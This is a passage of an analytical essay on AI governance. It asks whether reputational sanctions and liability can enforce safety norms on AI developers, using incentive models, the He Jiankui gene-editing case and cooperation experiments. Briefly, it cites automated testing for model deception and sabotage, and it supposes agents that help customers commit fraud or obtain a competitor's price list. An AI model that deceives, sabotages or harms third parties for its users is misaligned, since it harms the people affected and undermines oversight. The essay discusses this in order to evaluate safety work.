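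The research on reputational losses supports his first reason when customers are the ones who suffer. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, offers some evidence from AI itself, using results from Petri, an automated tool that tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from models in realistic conversations. Scores for such behaviour fell substantially during 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved. Rinehart credits competition with creating strong incentives to build better alignment tools. But he describes xAI, which competes in the same market, as "a different story altogether". He also grants that the improvement might not continue as models become more capable.

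Zuckerberg's words "with them" also limit the argument, because customers want agents aligned with their own interests. Someone who wants help with a fraud would prefer an agent that provides it, and a business might not ask many questions about how its agent obtained a competitor's price list. Competition for such customers gives a developer no reason to protect the people those customers harm.

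Competition can also work against caution. According to the newsletter Sources, Zuckerberg assumed in an August essay that once models can improve themselves, every competitive laboratory will have to devote substantial computing power to self-improvement or fall behind. He proposed that laboratories instead devote most of their computing power to serving people, and says that Meta has committed to this. But if his assumption is right, a laboratory that keeps such a commitment may fall behind rivals that do not.

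Liability covers outsiders better, since they can sue whether or not they are customers. Polluters' shareholders evidently took legal penalties seriously. AI developers may also have less legal protection than earlier internet companies, because a model helps create the content it displays, according to a Moody's report cited by Hindustan Times. The sums can be large. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Thomas reported. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, but if the claims were true, the prospect of liability had not prevented the harm.

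Liability is weakest for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but its owners can expect to lose only $1 billion, so they would not spend $2 billion to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers could cover such losses. Anthropic warns in its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

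In his post, Zuckerberg also called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that other laboratories "can just do this too". Customers and courts could use such a practice to tell careful developers from careless ones, but they would need to know what the evaluators must test and how much access they should have.

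## The argument that enforcement needs a prior standard

Customers and courts can favour careful developers only if they know what a careful developer does. This suggests an argument that reputational pressure has to wait for a standard:

1. A sanction changes a developer's conduct only if the developer can tell what would avoid it.
2. A sanction is heavy enough to matter only if many critics and audiences condemn the same conduct.
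3. Both conditions require a shared standard that exists before the sanction.

Pressure therefore cannot enforce a norm that nobody has specified.

This section tests premise 1. Premise 2 depends on how much critics disagree, and premise 3 on whether pressure can itself create a standard.

The reasoning behind premise 1 is that if critics will attack a developer whatever it does, their attacks may hurt it but give it no reason to change.

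### How a vague norm weakens a threat

Suppose a developer cares only about its own costs. Complying with a norm costs it *k*, and a reputational sanction would cost it *L*. It complies if:

*k* < (chance of a sanction if it does not comply − chance of a sanction if it does) × *L*

The formula includes the second probability because critics sometimes condemn companies that have done nothing wrong. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, make the same point about fines and credit it to a 1983 draft by I. P. L. P'ng of Stanford. If courts sometimes punish innocent people, the fine needed to deter an offence depends on how much more likely courts are to punish the guilty than the innocent.

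The numbers below are invented for illustration, with *k* = 15 and *L* = 100.

| | Clear norm | Vague norm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sanction without complying | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a sanction after complying | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss avoided by complying | 70 | 10 |
| Cost of complying | 15 | 15 |
| Does the developer comply? | Yes | No |

If half of all developers comply, critics sanction 45% of developers under either norm. But under the vague norm, four of every nine sanctioned developers have complied, compared with one in nine under the clear norm. The same amount of criticism can therefore deter violations or fail to, depending on how well critics distinguish developers that comply from those that don't.

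Critics could make up for vagueness with a heavier sanction: under the vague norm, a loss above 150 would be enough to induce compliance. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that a developer must know exactly what would satisfy its critics. With a loss of 100, the developer only has to believe that complying would cut its chance of a sanction by more than 15 percentage points.

Reputational pressure depends on the developer's own estimate of these chances. Even if critics all apply the same test, they will not influence a company that cannot guess what the test is.

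A vague norm can also give a developer a reason to hide information. Suppose the developer could publish a less detailed safety report at no cost, which would give critics less to attack and lower its chance of a sanction from 0.5 to 0.3. This would save it 20 in expected losses, while complying would save it 10 and cost 15.

### When uncertainty makes companies more careful

Uncertainty does not always weaken compliance. Calfee and Craswell consider people who choose how much risk to impose on others before they know how much a court will tolerate. For example, a railway decides how much to spend to keep its sparks from setting fire to nearby fields.

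This uncertainty affects the railway in two ways. It might take less care, because the court may turn out to be lenient and charge it nothing. It might also take more care, because each extra precaution lowers the chance that the court will find it liable at all. Calfee and Craswell compare the two effects at *x*\*, the level of risk that would be best for society as a whole:

[1 − F(*x*\*)] × H′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) × H(*x*\*)

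F(*x*) is the chance that a court will find a risk of *x* too high, and H(*x*) is the expected harm at that risk. F′ and H′ are the rates at which they rise with the risk. The first half of the expression is the extra harm from taking slightly more risk, multiplied by the chance that the railway will not have to pay for it. The second half is the increase in the railway's chance of having to pay, multiplied by the whole expected harm. The railway will take too much risk if the result is positive and too little, called over-compliance, if it is negative.

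An invented example shows why the amount of uncertainty matters. Suppose a day of safety testing costs a developer 1.5, and critics will impose a fixed loss of 100 if it tests for fewer days than they think it should.

- If the developer knows that they want 50 days, it tests for 50, at a cost of 75.
- If they might want anything from 41 to 60 days, with each number equally likely, every extra day in that range lowers the chance of a sanction by 5 percentage points. A day is then worth 5, so the developer tests for 60 days, at a cost of 90.
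- If they might want anything from 1 to 100 days, an extra day lowers the chance by only 1 point. It is worth less than it costs, and the developer does no testing.

The average demand is about 50 days each time. Moderate uncertainty makes the developer add a safety margin, and extreme uncertainty makes it give up.

The penalty for falling just short of a standard also matters. Courts sometimes make a violator pay for all the harm it causes, so even a slight violation is expensive. Uncertainty about the standard can then lead companies to over-comply or under-comply. If violators pay only for the harm beyond what they would have caused by complying, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then leads only to under-compliance. Being called reckless in a headline may damage a developer as much after a small lapse as after a large one, which would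 encourage over-compliance. Criticism in proportion to the lapse is fairer, but it gives developers less reason to do more than they think the norm requires.

Calfee and Craswell find that risk-averse companies are more inclined to over-comply when they might have to pay for the full harm. Under-compliance is most likely when the right amount of care would bring the risk almost to zero. The demand that developers make a catastrophe extremely unlikely resembles this case. The comparison is loose, though, because companies in the model pay according to the harm they are expected to cause, and critics may not judge harm so precisely.

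Baker and Raskolnikov write in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that legal uncertainty's ambiguous effect on compliance has been well known since a 1986 article by Craswell and Calfee. They add that uncertainty is bad for companies because it raises the chance that a regulator will object to what they do, and they gain nothing by far exceeding the requirement. This helps explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules, even less favourable ones. AI developers who expect criticism might want a standard for the same reason.

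*Probabilistic Compliance*, a later paper in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. It also argues that the market for legal advice reduces compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear. A vague norm can therefore change what companies do, but critics who rely on one cannot be sure it will make those companies safer.

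### Conduct that any version of the norm condemns

A developer can avoid the clear core of what a vague norm forbids without knowing exactly where the line is.

Suppose a developer that runs no tests has a 0.9 chance of a sanction, which would cost it 100. Basic tests cost 10 and lower the chance to 0.5. Thorough tests cost another 15 and lower it only to 0.4, because critics cannot easily tell them from basic ones. The total expected cost is 90 with no tests, 60 with basic tests and 65 with thorough tests, so the developer runs the basic tests. Pressure has enforced a minimum but not the more demanding part of the norm.

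### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their own children. Scientists quickly condemned the experiment, although they had never agreed on the exact conditions that would make such an experiment acceptable. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that sanctions need a detailed standard.

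Some guidance did exist. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalls that the organisers of a 2015 international summit had said any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible at that time. They had also made any future use depend on broad agreement in society. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) accused He Jiankui of breaking that condition.

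China's 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing but set no specific charge or sentence for violations, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive, concluding that trials "might be permitted" after more research, for compelling medical reasons, if there were no reasonable alternatives and researchers accepted strict oversight and were as open as possible. The committee conceded that its criteria were "necessarily vague" because societies, caregivers and patients would interpret them differently (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*).

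### How he claimed to have complied

A month later, He Jiankui applied to a hospital's ethics committee. In his application, he claimed that the US Academies had just approved editing human embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* The Academies have no power to approve experiments, and they had warned in their report that heritable editing was not ready for human trials.

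At a dinner after the news broke, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had served on the Academies' committee, asked him whether he understood the importance of its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied, according to Cohen.

He Jiankui relied on the vaguest words in the criteria. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and had tried to disable a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The fertility treatment included a reliable way to remove the virus from sperm, so the fathers were not going to infect their children. He argued instead that protecting the children from infection later in life was a compelling medical need. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for Do-Over for Rules on Creating “CRISPR Babies”* explains that people can avoid HIV without gene editing, but that the report had not defined "compelling" clearly enough to rule out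 his argument. He also claimed to have obtained adequate consent, though he had asked the couples himself, which can make people feel pressured, and had not fully explained the risks.

Other criteria left him less room for interpretation. He could hardly have met the demand for transparency, since he discussed his research at a scientific meeting in July 2017 without mentioning that the trial had begun. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the Academies' committee, said that he had broken all of the committee's rules.

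Despite the loose wording, He Jiankui could see that he would avoid condemnation by not implanting the embryos. In January 2017 he had told a meeting in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Several scientists warned him privately. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the Academies' report, spent at least half an hour telling him why the experiment was wrong, without realising that it was already under way. William Efcavitch, who advised his company, thought He Jiankui was much more likely to be demonised than celebrated.

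Premise 1 was therefore satisfied in this case, but the prospect of condemnation did not stop him. Cohen's account suggests two reasons. The application for the experiment compared it with in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize, so complying would have meant giving up the chance of similar fame. He also seems to have underestimated the reaction. Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, recalled that he appeared surprised by the criticism and asked whether he should mention the babies in his talk.

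### How scientists reacted

On 26 November, the organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, said only that whether he had followed the published guidance "remains to be determined", according to the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018). Two days later, after his talk, they called the experiment irresponsible and said it had "failed to conform with international norms". They cited an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed study, a failure to protect the people in it, and a lack of transparency.

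Cohen reports that more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration in which they called the research "crazy". He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had discussed opening a clinic with him, said they would not work together again. The geneticist George Church defended some aspects of the experiment, but few others did.

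The case therefore shows that people can agree to impose a heavy sanction without agreeing on a detailed rule, but not that they can do so without any norm. The 2015 statement had opposed all clinical use for the time being, and researchers already had duties to protect the people they experimented on. *Gene-edited babies*, a scientific critique of the experiment, calls it a gross violation of both Chinese regulations and an international consensus. Scientists had been vague about the conditions under which clinical use might eventually be allowed.

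### What the law did

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. He and two colleagues had pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*, and the court found that they had knowingly violated regulations and ethical principles. But the court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, and its judgment relied on their not being qualified doctors, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict.

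China then closed this gap. In December 2020 it created a specific crime of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos, Zou and colleagues note. Guidelines from July 2024 say that any clinical research on heritable editing is currently irresponsible and not allowed.

### What the condemnation enforced and left open

The condemnation upheld a simple rule that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet. It came too late to make He Jiankui follow the rule, so its value as enforcement depends on whether it deterred others. The evidence on this is weak. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov later argued for editing embryos to prevent deafness. Zou and colleagues say he has not done so because he failed to get official approval, and any scientist in China who tried it would now also risk prison. It is hard to tell how much reputational pressure adds to these legal barriers.

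Scientists still had not agreed on when heritable editing might become acceptable. The summit rejected a blanket moratorium, according to WJCT's *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium*, and its organisers called for work on standards that would allow future trials. Marcia McNutt and Victor Dzau, who led two of the US Academies, wrote in *U.S. NAS and NAM Presidents Issue Statement on the Second International Summit* that the affair had shown the need for "more specific standards and principles".

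A new commission set out to supply specific standards. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who had worked on the 2017 report, said in a STAT article republished by Scientific American that the commission might specify which animal experiments researchers had to do first, how much they had to know about the gene, and how to check an embryo's DNA before starting a pregnancy. Others thought the commission was addressing the wrong question. According to Michigan Public (2018), the bioethicist J. Benjamin Hurlbut asked why one man's crossing a line made it urgent to agree on how to cross it next time, rather than whether to cross it at all. People who agreed that He Jiankui had done wrong could still disagree about what the rule should be.

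Hurlbut also blamed the Academies for not drawing a firm enough line. Charo doubted that He Jiankui would have stopped even if her committee had called for a ban. She is probably right that clearer wording alone would not have stopped him, since China's guidelines already clearly prohibited the experiment and he went ahead anyway. But those guidelines carried no specific penalty, and under the formula, even a large difference between the two chances of a sanction does not deter someone who expects the loss to be small. A stricter report would at least have been harder to cite in an application to an ethics committee.

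Critics of AI developers will seldom be able to point to an act as clear as implanting an edited embryo. That is a single step, and any scientist can tell whether someone has taken it. A developer that tests a model too little may still have run hundreds of tests, and its critics would have to show that it ran the wrong ones or should have run more.

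## What happens when critics judge by different standards

According to premise 2, a sanction is heavy enough to matter only if many critics and audiences condemn the same conduct. Scientists agreed that He Jiankui should not have implanted edited embryos, but critics of AI developers may agree on much less. Suppose a developer has tested whether its model can help make biological weapons. Advocates of openness want it to publish the details, while biosecurity experts fear that the details would help an attacker. If each group can impose a loss of 40, the developer loses 40 whether or not it publishes, so under the deterrence formula the criticism gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

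Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast studied a more general version of this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). They asked whether people who disagree about what counts as wrong can deter wrongdoing by punishing it themselves, without a state.

### A seller that only a joint boycott can deter

In the model, a seller makes one delivery per period to each of two buyers, called Anna and Ben here, who pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can save money on a delivery, for example by using a slower carrier. Some of these savings make the goods worthless to the buyer, but each buyer judges which ones by a private standard. If Anna keeps no spare stock, a late delivery might stop her factory, while Ben would hardly notice one. Neither Ben nor the seller can find out at reasonable cost what Anna would consider a breach.

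The buyers have no court to turn to and can only refuse to buy for one period, which hurts them as well as the seller. Hadfield and Weingast assume that one buyer's boycott cannot deter the seller but a boycott by both can.

In this invented example, a seller charges 100 and spends 55 on a proper delivery, so it earns 45 on an honest sale. It values next period's profit at 90% of today's, so losing one sale next period costs it 40.5 and losing two costs it 81. Cheating Anna saves the seller 55, so it is profitable if only she boycotts, but not if Ben joins her.

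Ben has two reasons not to join a boycott of the seller. He does not care what happens to Anna, and once the seller has cheated her, a boycott would leave him worse off without recovering her money. He also cannot tell whether her complaint is justified. Anna could announce that the seller has wronged her, but her announcements would not deter a seller that could not predict them.

### What a common judge changes

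Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg. When a buyer complains, the institution announces its verdict, and if the delivery was wrongful, both buyers boycott the seller for one period. The seller can study earlier verdicts to learn what will get it boycotted.

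Anna will still disagree with some verdicts. Joining the boycotts is worthwhile for her if the institution condemns a large enough share, *r*, of the conduct that she considers wrongful:

*r* > [(1 − δ) / δ] × [(1 − θ)*V* − *P*] / (θ*V*)

Suppose that a good delivery is worth *V* = 200 to the buyer and the price is *P* = 100. The chance in each period that the seller could save money in a way she considers wrongful is θ = 0.2, and the weight she gives to the next period is δ = 0.9. A one-period boycott costs her the 60 she would otherwise expect to gain from buying. The formula gives *r* > 1/6, so she should join if the institution condemns more than a sixth of what she would condemn herself.

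This assumes that Ben will join too. The less confident she is that he will, the more closely the institution has to match her own views. The seller also considers how likely the buyers are to act. If each buyer had only a 60% chance of boycotting, the seller's expected loss would be about 49, and it would cheat.

Ben now has a selfish reason to punish a wrong done to Anna, because giving up 60 keeps his own protection in place. If he kept buying after a verdict against the seller, Anna and the seller would infer that he no longer found the institution useful. They would expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller would start cheating both buyers.

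Premise 2 is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because critics can have different values and even disagree about most cases, as long as they all act on the same verdicts.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that the institution needs several qualities to keep the buyers' support. Its verdicts must be stable and general enough for people to predict its decisions in new cases. It should be neutral, and buyers should be able to present their own arguments. Someone must also have the authority to settle doubtful cases. Otherwise, when Ben fails to boycott, Anna cannot tell whether he has abandoned the system or merely read the case differently. Hadfield and Weingast expect cooperation could survive a little of this ambiguity, but they do not prove it. Their proof shows that such an order can last once it exists, but not how it would begin.

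The model also assumes that everyone can see every delivery, but outsiders rarely see a developer's safety tests. And the institution has to serve only the people needed for the boycott. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, a peasant whose business is not needed to deter the seller. The rules could then leave out wrongs against peasants. A safety standard enforced by customers might likewise leave out harm to people who aren't customers.

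### Why it matters whom someone refuses to help

A boycott in this model lasts one period and does not affect the boycotter's reputation, but in real communities people also judge those who punish. Researchers study this through models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* describes the standard version, in which one person (the donor) can give up *c* so that another (the recipient) gains *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, a donor who refuses keeps 1, but misses out on 3 if the next person refuses to help her because of it.

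If observers think worse of anyone who refuses to help, refusing to help a cheat damages a person's own reputation, so people have a reason to go on helping cheats. Observers can avoid this by thinking worse of a person for refusing to help someone only when that someone has a good reputation.

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules of judgement that could sustain cooperation. Under the rules they considered, an observer labels the donor good or bad according to what she did, her previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. They found eight successful rules, now known as the "leading eight". The table gives the donor's new reputation under these rules.

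| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good donor helps | Good | Depends on the rule |
| Good donor refuses | Bad | Good |
| Bad donor helps | Good | Depends on the rule |
| Bad donor refuses | Bad | Depends on the rule |

The eight rules agree on five of the cases. Each of the other three can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. All of them let a bad donor recover her reputation by helping someone good, and let a good donor refuse someone bad without losing hers. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives the leading eight mathematically as part of a more general result that allows for several kinds of error.

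Both results assume that reputations are public. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, under this assumption, a central authority judges each act and everyone adopts its verdict. The authority may make mistakes, but people never disagree about anyone's reputation.

### How one disagreement spreads

Suppose four developers with good reputations, A, B, C and D, warn each other about security flaws. They judge each other by one of the leading eight rules, but each makes its own judgements. B decides that A tested its latest model too little, while C and D think A tested it enough. B stops sending warnings to A.

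B believes it was justified in refusing a bad company, but C and D believe the company was good, so they now consider B bad and stop sending it warnings. B still considers itself good, so it concludes that C and D have behaved badly too.

| Company | B's opinion | C's and D's opinion | Reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | Good | They judged A's tests differently |
| B | Good | Bad | B refused A |
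| C | Bad | Good | C refused B |
| D | Bad | Good | D refused B |

One disagreement about A has become a disagreement about all four companies, although they all applied the same rule. B has also lost access to warnings, even if it was right about A's tests.

A public verdict on the tests would have prevented this. C and D would accept B's refusal as justified if the verdict went against A. If it went in A's favour, B would know beforehand that refusing would damage its own reputation. Even a mistaken verdict would stop the quarrel from spreading, but all four companies would then be wrong about A.

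Hilbe and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members judged each other privately and sometimes misperceived what they saw. Most of the leading eight strategies were no longer stable, and even when one took hold, frequent errors could greatly reduce cooperation. Under these conditions, a person no longer has a single reputation. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) instead calculates what proportion of the population thinks well of each person and how these proportions change over time.

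Some rules limit the damage better than others. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how quickly the leading eight recover from a single disagreement, and traces the differences to how observers judge a good person who helps a bad one. In the example, C and D kept sending warnings to A. If B had condemned anyone who helped a bad company, it would have turned against C and D even before they refused to help B. Critics who boycott a developer can therefore avoid some quarrels if they don't also boycott everyone who still works with it.

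Another remedy is to make reputations public again. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, modelled an institution that observes people and broadcasts a verdict on each. They found conditions under which people voluntarily come to rely on its verdicts instead of their own.

### Feuds over what is fair

These models assume people follow simple rules. Economists have also tested how real people punish each other, usually in a public goods game. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it among the whole group. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her money. In many versions, players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings.

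It is easy to say who is shirking when everyone benefits equally from a shared pool. But suppose four players have 20 tokens each and keep whatever they don't contribute, and each token in the pool earns 0.6 for each of two players and 0.3 for each of the other two. If all four contribute everything, the first two earn 48 each and the others earn 24 each. If the two who benefit less contribute only 5 tokens each while the others still contribute 20, all four earn 30. A player who contributes 5 is free-riding if fairness means equal contributions, but has done her share if it means equal earnings. If another player fines her, she may think he is the one behaving badly and fine him back.

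In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave players different benefits from a shared pool to test how disagreement over standards affects punishment. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when players could appeal to conflicting rules. The threat of feuds helped keep contributions up, but the cost of feuds cancelled out the gains.

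Other experiments had more mixed results. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, found that even people with no stake in the game had conflicting views on who should contribute what. Contributions in all their groups declined towards zero without punishment, but settled at different levels in different types of groups when punishment was possible. In *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, punishment raised contributions only when players started with equal amounts of money.

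Unequal benefits or wealth may affect behaviour for reasons other than disagreement, so these experiments test premise 2 only indirectly. *Normative Disagreement and Public Good Provision in (Changing) Groups* reports a more direct test. The experimenters asked people how much each player ought to contribute, then put them into groups whose members either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement did not prevent cooperation. Players punished low contributors, but did not use punishment to impose their own view of the right amount.

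The result suggests that people can enforce the part of a norm they agree on and tolerate disagreement about the rest. AI companies differ in similar ways to the players. A small developer might think companies should spend on safety in proportion to their revenue, while a large one might want every company to run the same tests. Both could still condemn a company that ran no tests.

### Telling people what others do or approve of

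Punishment can also fail because the person punished does not see it as enforcing a shared norm. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, studied this in a trust game with 418 participants at the University of Pennsylvania, half of them investors and half trustees. In each of ten rounds, an investor with 8 units of money (worth $4) could send none, half or all of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. Investors could ask for half of the tripled amount, and nearly always did.

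In some sessions, a trustee who ignored the request paid a fine of 5 units. Obeying always cost more, at 6 units after a small transfer and 12 after a large one. Some participants also learned either that most people in an earlier session had returned at least half, or that most people surveyed had said trustees should do so. The table shows the average share of the tripled money that trustees returned.

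| | Small transfer | Large transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No fine or information | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Told what others did | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Told what others approved of | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Fine only | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Fine, and told what others did | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Fine, and told what others approved of | 42.7% | 31.6% |

Only two of the combinations differed significantly from having no fine or information. After small transfers, the share of trustees who met the request in full rose from 40% to 77% when they faced a fine and knew that others thought they should return half. After large transfers, the share who returned nothing doubled from 26% to 52% when trustees faced a fine and knew only what others had done.

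The information did not specify whether it referred to small or large transfers. Bicchieri and colleagues suspect that trustees who had received large transfers assumed that others had returned half only when the transfer was small, and so resented the fine. A follow-up with 178 students supports this. Asked about large transfers, 53% guessed that the most common view was that trustees should return at least half, but only 21% guessed that trustees usually did so.

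The evidence for backfiring is weaker than it appears in the table, because the comparisons treated repeated choices by the same trustee as independent. In regressions that accounted for the repetition, the estimated fall was between 10 and 12 percentage points, and one of the two estimates was significant only at the 10% level.

If companies react similarly, a critic may persuade a developer more by showing that its rivals think every developer should publish system cards than by saying only that the rivals publish them. The developer might reply that its rivals' models are more dangerous, or that publishing costs them less. Even clear disapproval may not be enough when compliance is expensive. In the experiment, clear disapproval made up for a fine that was 1 unit too low, but not for one that was 7 units too low.

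### Groups that state a norm first

A group can also reduce disagreement by asking its members for their views before anyone acts. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, tested this with students in Zurich, in groups that usually had 12 members. In each of 20 rounds, the students chose between four versions of a public goods game:

- nobody could punish anyone;
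- players could punish each other;
- players could punish each other, but first said how much they thought each person should contribute; or
- players first said how much each person should contribute, and then only a judge they had elected could punish.

In the last two versions, the students saw the average of their suggestions before they contributed, but it was not binding. Every player received 20 points to contribute or keep, and could see what everyone else in the same version had contributed. Taking 3 points from someone cost 1 point. The punisher paid this in the second and third versions, and the whole group shared it in the fourth.

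Almost none of the 128 students chose peer punishment without a stated norm. After a few rounds, about 45% chose peer punishment with a stated norm and 55% chose the elected judge. Average contributions in both groups were about 90% of the maximum in the first round and soon approached 100%. In earlier experiments on peer punishment without a stated norm, the cost of punishing often cancelled out the benefits of cooperation.

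Fehr and Williams repeated the experiment without the suggestions. Under peer punishment, contributions and earnings were significantly lower over the first 12 rounds. Fewer students chose peer punishment from the start, and only about 30% chose it in the last five rounds, compared with about 45% when players could state a norm. Groups with elected judges did worse for at most the first three rounds. A trusted judge can apparently replace a stated norm to some extent, and a standards authority for AI might one day play a similar role.

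An earlier study by Fehr and Schurtenberger found that the suggestions had no effect when nobody could punish. Students could also leave a version they disliked, and the more cooperative ones were the first to move to the two that worked best. When the experimenters instead assigned another 128 students to versions, groups with an elected judge still came to cooperate, but took considerably longer.

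The norm was easy to state for these students because they all had the same number of points and benefited equally from the pool, so one number was enough to describe what each should do. AI developers would have to agree on which tests to run, which results are too dangerous and what to do about them. They also differ in size and in how much they would lose from a delay, so asking for their views might reveal a conflict without resolving it.

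### From students to companies

The Zurich students earned an average of 62 Swiss francs, while a developer that delays a model may lose millions of dollars. Developers also have lawyers and boards, and may deal with the same rivals for years. They might retaliate less than the students did because a feud would be expensive, or more because they can afford one. The experiments are better evidence that disagreement can weaken punishment than of how much it would weaken punishment among developers.

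A few well-informed companies may agree more easily than a large population. The leading developers employ people who read the same research and often know one another. They could also show test results to the same outside evaluators, which would remove disagreements caused by people seeing different evidence. *Cooperation and Conflict* argues more generally that scholars have greatly overstated how often mixed groups without formal enforcement fall into conflict.

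But shared evidence would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could look at the same test result and disagree about whether to release the model, and each might favour the answer that suited its own product. Unlike the players in these games, developers also gain from each other's bad publicity, so one might keep disagreeing even after privately accepting that its rival was right.

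Critics may not need to agree if one audience is powerful enough. In the example of the seller, suppose Anna bought twice as much as before. Her boycott would then cost the seller 81, more than the 55 it could save by cheating her on one of her two orders, and she would not need Ben's help. A developer may depend just as heavily on one investor, one supplier of computing power or one government. In such a case, many critics are not necessary, contrary to Premise 2. The developer still has to know what the decisive audience will punish, and that audience may not share other critics' concerns. A government that buys a model for its own offices might cancel the contract over unreliable answers but ignore a missing system card.

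## Whether pressure can create the norm it enforces

According to premise 3, a shared standard has to exist before critics can pressure anyone with it. But critics might start by condemning conduct they dislike, and a standard might form as companies respond.

### How a wish for approval can produce a norm

In *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, the legal scholar McAdams (1997) explains how reputational pressure could create a norm. People want others to think well of them, and they can often think less of someone else without effort or risk. This eases the problem that critics bear the burden of enforcement while everyone shares the benefits. Someone still has to find out what a company did, but people who hear about it can lower their opinion of the company without taking on that burden.

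In his theory, a norm can arise if:

- most people in a group agree that some conduct deserves approval or disapproval;
- there is some risk that others will find out who engages in it; and
- people in the group know both of these things.

Reputational pressure can create a norm even if nobody has written a rule and the practice is not yet common. McAdams accepts that losing esteem often matters very little compared with losing money. But he argues that even a weak desire for esteem can produce a powerful norm, as people struggle not to be the odd one out or, in some cases, compete to be heroic.

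An invented example shows how such a norm could spread. Suppose five developers would rather not publish safety reports, but would do so to avoid losing more than 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points of public esteem respectively. People already think a little less of companies that stay silent, so a silent developer loses 2 points, plus another 2 for each rival that publishes. At first only the developer with a threshold of 1 publishes. The others then lose 4 points by staying silent, so the second developer publishes too, and the process continues until all five do. If the second developer's threshold were 5 instead of 3, the process would stop after the first. If people thought no less of a silent company until a rival had published, no developer would publish.

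Esteem depends on what people believe about a company, which may differ from what it does. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, point out that someone who misbehaves secretly loses no esteem, and that someone can gain it by fooling others. Good conduct that nobody knows about earns no esteem. The wish for esteem should therefore spread practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a document, more than ones they can't, such as testing a model carefully.

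McAdams's theory requires people to agree beforehand on what is good or bad, but it does not require a prior rule. Most people who work on AI safety would probably think better of a company for reporting its test results, so a norm of reporting could grow from their approval. They disagree much more about what pace of development is safe. Criticism of a company's pace might still persuade some of them, but until it does, the company will gain about as much esteem as it loses.

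### Google's 90-day deadline for software flaws

In 2014 Google began imposing a standard on other software companies without waiting for them to accept it.

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the software's vendor and keeps the details secret while the vendor prepares a patch. Researchers and vendors have long argued about when to publish the details. Publishing early may help attackers, but waiting indefinitely gives the vendor little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw themselves.

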